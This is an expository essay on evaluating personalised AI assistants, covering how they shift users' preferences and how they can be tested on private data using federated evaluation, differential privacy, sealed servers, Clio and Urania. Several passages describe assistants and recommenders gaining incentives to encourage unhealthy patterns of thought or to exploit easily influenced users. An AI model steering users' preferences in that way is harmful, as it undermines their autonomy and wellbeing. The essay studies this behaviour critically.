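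Existing training methods resemble several rows of the table. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained on clicks are like the real-time objective, and assistants trained on people's ratings of finished answers are like the final objective. A developer who fits a reward model to one user and then trains the assistant to score well on it may be using the initial objective. Their example is Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then has an incentive to encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. Updating the reward model later might not help, because by then he may want to stay as he is.

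Scoring an assistant by the user's initial preferences doesn't even remove its incentive to change the user. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would come to hate the life. An assistant that maximises his original preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one after he has come to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids such results by requiring an assistant to score at least as well as doing nothing under every set of preferences the user might come to have. Suppose that without either assistant the man would listen to the radio, which scores 5 by his original taste and 4 by his new one. Both assistants pass, and the rule doesn't rank one above the other because each scores higher under one of the two tastes. If the radio scored 7 by his original taste, Assistant 2 would fail, whether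 it led him to conspiracy videos or to jazz.

### Learning, persuasion, habit and adaptation

None of these objectives takes account of how a preference changed, which is often what people care about. Suppose that after three months with assistant B, the nurse has no patience for any explanation longer than three lines. There are at least four possible reasons:

- **Learning.** She knows the basics now and doesn't need them repeated.
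- **Persuasion.** B has told her that busy professionals do better with short answers.
- **Habit.** She has read so many short answers that long ones feel wrong.
- **Adaptation to limited options.** B never gives long explanations, so she has stopped wanting them.

Jon Elster wrote about the last of these in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He argues that people form adaptive preferences without noticing, to escape the frustration of wanting what they can't have. He distinguishes adaptation from learning by whether the preference reverses when circumstances change back. For example, someone may come to prefer the city after moving there from the country. If they still prefer it after moving back, they have probably learned something about the two places, whereas a return to preferring the country means they adapted to each place.

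The evaluator can apply this test by giving the nurse long explanations from assistant A for two weeks. If she starts wanting them again, her impatience was probably habit or adaptation. If she skips them for drugs she knows but reads them closely for unfamiliar ones, learning is more likely. To check for persuasion, a tutor can make the best case for longer explanations and see whether she changes her mind. The evaluator can also check whether what B told her was true. *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), proposes a similar rule: an assistant should not increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape a user's preferences. These tests can fail, since a strong habit may last longer than two weeks and persuasion with good reasons is hard to tell from teaching.

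L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a reason not to treat the earlier preferences as the real ones and the later ones as the assistant's work. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about. If learning to love jazz is even slightly like this, the man's original 6 was partly a guess about music he couldn't yet hear properly.

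In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew suggests combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves in a weighted average. If w is the weight on the man's original taste, Assistant 2 scores 6w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 3w. Assistant 1 scores 8 if the evaluator counts only the tastes he actually has under it, so Assistant 2 wins when w is below one third. If the evaluator also counts the jazz lover he would have become under Assistant 2, Assistant 1 scores 8w + 5(1 − w), or 5 + 3w, and Assistant 2 wins when w is below two thirds. With equal weights, Assistant 2 scores 7.5, which loses to Assistant 1's 8 if the jazz lover is excluded and beats its 6.5 if he is included.

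### What would have changed anyway

An evaluator has to establish that the assistant caused a shift in preferences before asking whether the shift was good, because people's preferences change a great deal on their own. For *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences seven times over 13 weeks. They also named an event planned for the next two weeks, such as a new experience, and rated six preferences it might affect, both before and after the event.

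The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This happened after 17.5% of 470 events. With a threshold of one point, the figure was 69.6%. These changes include ordinary inconsistency in how people rate things. The estimate also leaves out cancelled events, which could have shown how much ratings move when nothing happens. Most participants were young and worked in data annotation or AI training. Still, a large change in someone's preferences over a few weeks is not strong evidence that an assistant caused it.

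Assistants can also fail by missing changes in a user's preferences. Li and colleagues tested 25 models on invented users whose preferences had changed after a life event. When the models answered wrongly, all 25 chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to estimate what an assistant adds to these natural changes. The researchers train a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences change. They then simulate these users with a new recommender and with one that shows items at random, which serves as the "natural" baseline. They score each chosen item by the user's preferences at the time, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have had under the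 baseline. If a recommender scores well only by users' preferences at the time, it has probably changed those preferences.

They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew.

| Recommender trained for long-term engagement | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a penalty for shifts | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
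| With a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to both baselines. The penalised recommender was trained to keep them close, so a harder test is whether the method works when the program has to learn how preferences change. In that test, the method still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it badly underestimated the damage from one unpenalised recommender, giving it a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36.

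Kanwal and Tran propose a budget for influence. At each time t, Δ(t) is the distance between the preferences expected with the assistant and those expected under a baseline. The assistant must satisfy

ΣΔ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

where B is the total budget and δ is meant to limit the speed of change. As written, though, δ limits how far preferences can be from the baseline at any time, however slowly they got there. The total has a similar effect, because a lasting change uses up more of the budget every week. If the jazz lover stays three points from his baseline, a budget of 60 lasts only 20 weeks after the change, even if he is delighted with it. The proposal has no experiments behind it and leaves the limits and the baseline open. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education.

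The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Assistant B may have changed the nurse's preferences a lot compared with no help, but very little compared with a good tutor. Random content is a poor baseline for her because people don't normally get random answers to questions about drugs.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses a more demanding baseline, the opinion changes in deliberative polls, where people discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. The average opinion changes across 4,088 conversations with language models correlated with those in the polls. But the polls reduced political polarisation, and the researchers found no evidence that the conversations did. Even a perfect match between the averages wouldn't show that any one person had changed their mind for good reasons.

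The evaluator can't observe any of these baselines for the nurse and has only three imperfect substitutes. Her own forecast is easy to collect, but economists have found that people underestimate how much their tastes will change, a pattern called projection bias. Measuring her preferences several times before she starts using the assistant can show how much they usually change, but not how a new job or an exam would have changed them. Other nurses who don't use the assistant can show what is typical.

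Suppose those nurses' liking for short answers rises by an average of 0.2 points over three months, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and hers rises by 2. If the changes follow a bell curve, about one in nine of the other nurses would show a rise at least as large as hers without the assistant. B may have caused her shift, but we can't establish that from this comparison.

### Evidence that assistants shift preferences

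Randomised experiments can show that assistants change people on average. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side tended to write in favour of that side, and their opinions in a survey afterwards leaned the same way. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that a writing assistant needn't have an explicit agenda to have such effects, since it always has to suggest some arguments and framings over others.

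A survey straight after the task can't show whether a change lasts. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) uses a better design. The researchers recorded 124 people's judgements on 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, each person discussed the dilemmas with one of two models programmed with different moral outlooks, then judged them again. Two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas once more on their own.

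The most relevant recent evidence, on whom people want to confide in, comes from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

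Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one again, but the participants' original choices suggest a different emphasis. Among the people in the final analysis, the shares changed as follows:

| Assigned partner | Chose AI before | Would choose AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap came from people moving away from AI after talking to a stranger, rather than towards it after talking to an AI. This may be because participants found the strangers less judgemental than they expected. Nobody in the experiment was asked twice without a conversation in between, so the design can't show how much the conversation itself changed either group's preferences.

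Shi and colleagues also analysed the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, comparing the groups by their assigned topic. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and whether they would choose to talk to a human, and they could choose both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
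| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The non-personal group, which serves as a baseline, barely changed its preferences, so a month of using ChatGPT doesn't seem to be enough by itself to change them. The subject of the conversations mattered. People whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were also more likely to prefer AI at the end of the study, but people who wanted that kind of support may have prompted ChatGPT to give it.

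The result calls for caution because the personal and non-personal groups already differed by 11 points at the start, more than chance usually produces. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, so uneven dropout may have contributed to that difference. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the initial differences and still found a clear effect. However, they measured what people said they would do, not whom they actually turned to, and the trial had no group without AI.

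A month of personal conversations therefore seems to have changed whom people wanted to confide in, but there was no detectable change in loneliness or social life, which Fang and colleagues had looked for. Whether that counts against ChatGPT depends on whether the evaluator judges by people's wellbeing, their initial preferences or their final ones.

### Recording a shift in one user

The nurse can't have a control group, but she can keep a record of her preferences and use it to judge the earlier ones by her later standards, and the later ones by her earlier standards.

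1. Before she starts using B, she judges 40 pairs of answers without knowing where they came from, and judges them again a week later. This shows how consistent she is without B.
2. She writes down which changes in herself she would welcome and which she wouldn't. She might welcome needing less background, but not asking her colleagues fewer questions.
3. After three months with B, she judges the same 40 pairs without seeing her earlier choices.
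4. She stops using B for two weeks and judges them once more. If her choices return to what they were, the change was probably a habit. If they don't, it may be learning or carryover.
5. Only then does she read her earlier choices and her list, and say which changes she endorses.

The order of the last steps matters because people readily accept an answer presented as their own, as in Wu's experiment. When Kirk and colleagues showed people their old descriptions of an ideal AI, the high rate of agreement may have reflected this tendency as well as stable preferences. Asking people to choose again before they see their old answers avoids this problem.

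If the nurse gives the same answer as before on 80% of the pairs after a week but only 55% after three months, her preferences have probably changed. A fall to 70% could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error with 40 pairs is about 20 points. Someone other than B's developer should keep the record, since models trained on user feedback can learn to exploit the users who are easiest to influence.

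If she approved of a change both in her list and in her later verdict, the evaluator can reasonably count it in B's favour, provided there is reason to think B caused it. If she disapproved both times, it counts against B. The two may also conflict, as when she objected in her list to asking her colleagues fewer questions but now does so and says she prefers it. B may have produced her later approval, or she may have objected earlier because she didn't know how useful B would be. The evaluator should report both verdicts and what happened during the two weeks without B. If she went back to asking her colleagues and was glad of it, her original objection deserves more weight.

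## Evaluating on private data without exposing it

The nurse's record now includes two years of emails, her conversations with assistant B, her quiz scores and a diary of whom she saw. It is the best evidence available of how well B serves her, but the emails mention patients and the diary is too private to share with a developer. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026), which tested its approach on 15 people, describes the same conflict. Researchers can publish film ratings for others to reuse, but not someone's combined searches, purchases and viewing. How to evaluate on such data without releasing it is still an open question.

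### Keeping the data on the device

The safest option is to run the whole test on the nurse's laptop and show the result only to her. This suits someone choosing an assistant for herself, but the developer learns nothing and no outsider can check the result.

In federated evaluation, the scores leave the device and the data stay. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (2019) sets out the steps:

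1. A server sends the same general model to many devices.
2. Each device splits its user's data into a training part and a test part.
3. It trains a personal version of the model on the training part.
4. It scores both versions on the test part and sends the two sets of scores to the server.
5. The server plots how the differences are spread across users.

The spread shows whether personalisation has made the model worse for some people. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) warns that one device often has so little data that its result is very uncertain, and that only totals across many devices are meaningful. That is true for a developer choosing settings for everyone, but the nurse needs her own result, so she has to collect more data, such as her 200 blind comparisons.

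Scores can also give things away. If a device reports a score for questions about depression, the server learns that its owner asks them.

### How much noise privacy needs

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person's data. Take two datasets, x and x′, that differ only in one person's data. A program M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for any set of possible results E,

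P(M(x) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in E)

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly looser version that adds a small allowance to the right-hand side. At ε = 1, the nurse's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Someone who started with even odds between two guesses about her could end up at most 73% sure.

Programs achieve this by adding random noise. Suppose a developer publishes the mean of n users' scores, one score each, between 0 and 1. Changing one user's score moves the mean by at most 1/n, and to hide a change of that size the program needs noise (from what statisticians call a Laplace distribution) with a standard deviation of

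√2 / (nε)

The last column below shows the ordinary uncertainty from which users happened to take part, if their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Users | Privacy noise at ε = 1 | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | – |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.003 |

For more than about 22 users, the noise added for privacy is smaller than the sampling error, so it makes the result only a little less accurate. For one user, the noise is larger than the full range of scores. If the nurse scored 0.6, the published figure would fall below 0 or above 1 about 61% of the time. Asking her more questions wouldn't help, because the guarantee has to cover all her data together, and her average could still be anything from 0 to 1. A result about one person therefore has to stay with that person, and developers can publish only comparisons across many users.

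Each additional result published about the same users weakens the privacy guarantee. Knop and Liu (2025) explain in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that two results that each satisfy ε satisfy only 2ε together. Weekly results at ε = 1 would add up to 52 over a year, which is practically no protection. To keep the year's total at 1, each week's noise would have to be 52 times as large. The noise would then be 0.007 for 10,000 users, which is tolerable, but 0.74 for 100 users, which makes the results useless. So even when a small group can be measured once with little noise, tracking it over time requires much more.

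### Judging inside a sealed environment

A phone or laptop may be too weak to run a good model judge. The judge can instead run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a server whose memory is encrypted so that even the company operating the server can't read it. The environment can also prove to outsiders which program it is running.

In October 2025, Google announced such a system for Recorder, a transcription app for Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how the system uses some transcripts from users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". The phone encrypts each transcript, and a key service, also in a sealed environment, unlocks it only for programs whose code is public. A small language model then sorts the transcripts into topics, such as reminders or business meetings. Google receives only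 the noisy totals, with ε = 1.

So far this system measures what people use Recorder for, not how well it serves them. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a model judge could rate Recorder's summaries in the same way, but *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) still lists this as future work. The system runs on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 transcripts in a batch, but it doesn't work well with larger models.

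Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that the guarantee covers each upload separately, although Google's announcement calls it "user-level". If a phone uploads ten times, its owner's ε can reach 10, so developers who want to protect whole users have to plan uploads carefully. Cheu and colleagues add that information may still leak through side channels, such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a computation takes.

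Google's newer method relies less on hardware. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a form of encryption that lets servers add up numbers from many phones without decrypting any individual number. Google is introducing it to measure how well the detectors work in SafetyCore, an Android service that protects users from unwanted content. The method produces totals, so using it to evaluate an assistant would require each phone to first turn its user's conversations into scores.

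### Summarising conversations with Clio

Counting works only if the evaluator knows what to count. Clio, the tool behind the disempowerment study, looks for patterns that nobody specified in advance. It turns conversations into descriptions of large groups of conversations, and analysts see only these descriptions (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details.
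2. Clio converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones.
3. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

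In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Tamkin and colleagues also checked 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. But when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops two privacy protections, the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

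*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in spring 2026 in which Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR use the tool. Each team designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The teams received descriptions and counts of groups of conversations but could not read the conversations themselves, which made badly worded questions hard to detect. They first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

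Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that a model asked to find a fault in every conversation will find one, however small. It also warns that Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy only on topics, not on the judgements an evaluator of an assistant would want, such as those about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings.

For the pilot, privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that layered protections without a mathematical guarantee can leak private information.

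The greater loss for anyone studying a single user is that user's history. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio never analyses any individual's behaviour, and each study in the pilot drew its own random sample. In the disempowerment study, Sharma and colleagues write that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they defined disempowerment within one situation. They expect repeated episodes to compound, as people act on distorted beliefs and end up in circumstances that don't reflect their values, but they couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next.

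Developers can study individual users over time with their consent. Anthropic tells participants in its research interviews that it may compare their answers across studies and combine them with summaries of how they use Claude.

### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Google's Urania produces summaries like Clio's but doesn't rely on a model to leave out private details. It groups the conversations with a method that adds noise, and skips groups that are too small after noise is added to their size. A model then picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each summary using only the group's most common keywords, not the conversations.

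Liu and colleagues compared Urania's results with summaries from a simplified version of Clio. Urania covered 91% of the same topics with no noise, 72% with a little noise, and only 8% at the strictest setting, as the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even that setting isn't very strict, because its parts add up to an ε of about 5, which allows one conversation to make a result 148 times as likely. The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, so it is weaker for people who have many.

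Two of the tests are less informative than they seem. In one, an attacker tried to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the unprotected version, where 0.5 is guessing, so it barely worked on either. In the other, a model judge preferred the private summaries to the unprotected ones in 62–70% of comparisons. But when a model scored each kind separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5, and a preference between two poor summaries doesn't mean much. *SHIP* (2026), a newer differentially private method, uses a more practical test in which a program answers the same questions using only each method's published output.

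Clio's minimum group sizes and Urania's noise remove rare cases first, by design. This is a problem for judging personalisation, because these methods are most likely to hide faults that affect only a few unusual users. If B fails mainly for nurses who study at four in the morning, their complaints may never form a group large enough to appear.

### Donated and invented data

Some users are willing to share their conversations. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) presents a browser extension that records a volunteer's chats with various models and lets the volunteer rate them. The chats stay on the volunteer's computer for 24 hours, during which the volunteer can delete any they want to keep private. A program then removes names, addresses and phone numbers before the researchers publish the rest.

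When users donate their chats, evaluators can read the conversations, which they can't do with Clio, and can follow each donor over time through a random ID. Linking the chats also makes donors easier to identify, since details scattered over fifty chats may together describe only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that nobody should assume a shared text is fully anonymous, and that donors can't recall copies others have already downloaded. The nurse also can't consent for her patients.

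Deleting the most private chats biases the evidence. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of a user's ordinary questions well but only 60% of her private ones, and a fifth of her questions are private. The assistant's true rate is 84%, but if she donates only the ordinary chats, an evaluator will measure 90%.

Invented data, such as PersonaBench's documents, avoid these problems, but then no real person's verdict can show that the test was wrong.

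| Method | What outsiders receive | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the user's device | Nothing | The result |
| Federated evaluation | Scores from each device | The reasons for a bad score |
| Sealed environment | Noisy totals | Individual results and rare cases |
| Clio | Descriptions and sizes of large groups | Rare cases and any user's history |
| Urania | Summaries based on noisy keyword counts | Most topics, at strict settings |
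| Donation | The conversations a user chose to share | The ones the user deleted |
| Invented users | Everything | A real user's reaction |

### A workable arrangement

The nurse wants to know which assistant is better for her, and the developer wants to know how many people B helps or harms. Both can get an answer if the detailed result stays with the nurse.

1. Her laptop builds a test from her past requests, and she corrects any items she wouldn't want an assistant to imitate.
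2. Both assistants answer the requests. B's developer already has the ones she sent to B, but testing A would give them to a second company. To avoid this, A has to run on her laptop or in a sealed environment. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a cloud service of this kind for personal data.
3. A judge on her laptop, already checked against her own choices, compares the answers. She decides the cases where it is unsure.
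4. The laptop shows her the full result, including the answers that failed.
5. If she agrees, it sends one encrypted item: whether B did better than A, about the same or worse. The servers add up the items from all users and release noisy totals.

Suppose 10,000 people take part, and B does better for 6,000, about the same for 3,000 and worse for 1,000. At ε = 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about three people. The developer learns that B is worse for roughly one user in ten, without learning which users those are.

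The judge is the arrangement's main weak point, especially if B's developer supplies it. A judge trained on the same feedback as B may share B's faults and reward the same flattery. Checking it against the nurse's choices won't expose this if she likes the flattery too. The proofs that a sealed environment offers can show outsiders that the system hides the nurse's data without showing that it judged the assistants fairly. In the system that Cheu and colleagues describe, for example, the policy that phones check before uploading fixes the level of noise but not the instructions the model receives, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever they are. The nurse would do better to use a judge from another company and have a pharmacist she trusts check some of the answers.

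The developer also can't inspect the failures. From the totals, the developer knows that B served about 1,000 people worse, but not whether it forgot their preferences, bored them or gave them bad advice. More detailed categories would help a little, if someone thought of the right ones beforehand. Otherwise the developer has to ask for examples. The nurse could remove her patients' details from one failed conversation and send it in, which would give the developer a real failure to fix. But the developer would see only failures that she or the judge had noticed and that she didn't mind showing to a stranger.
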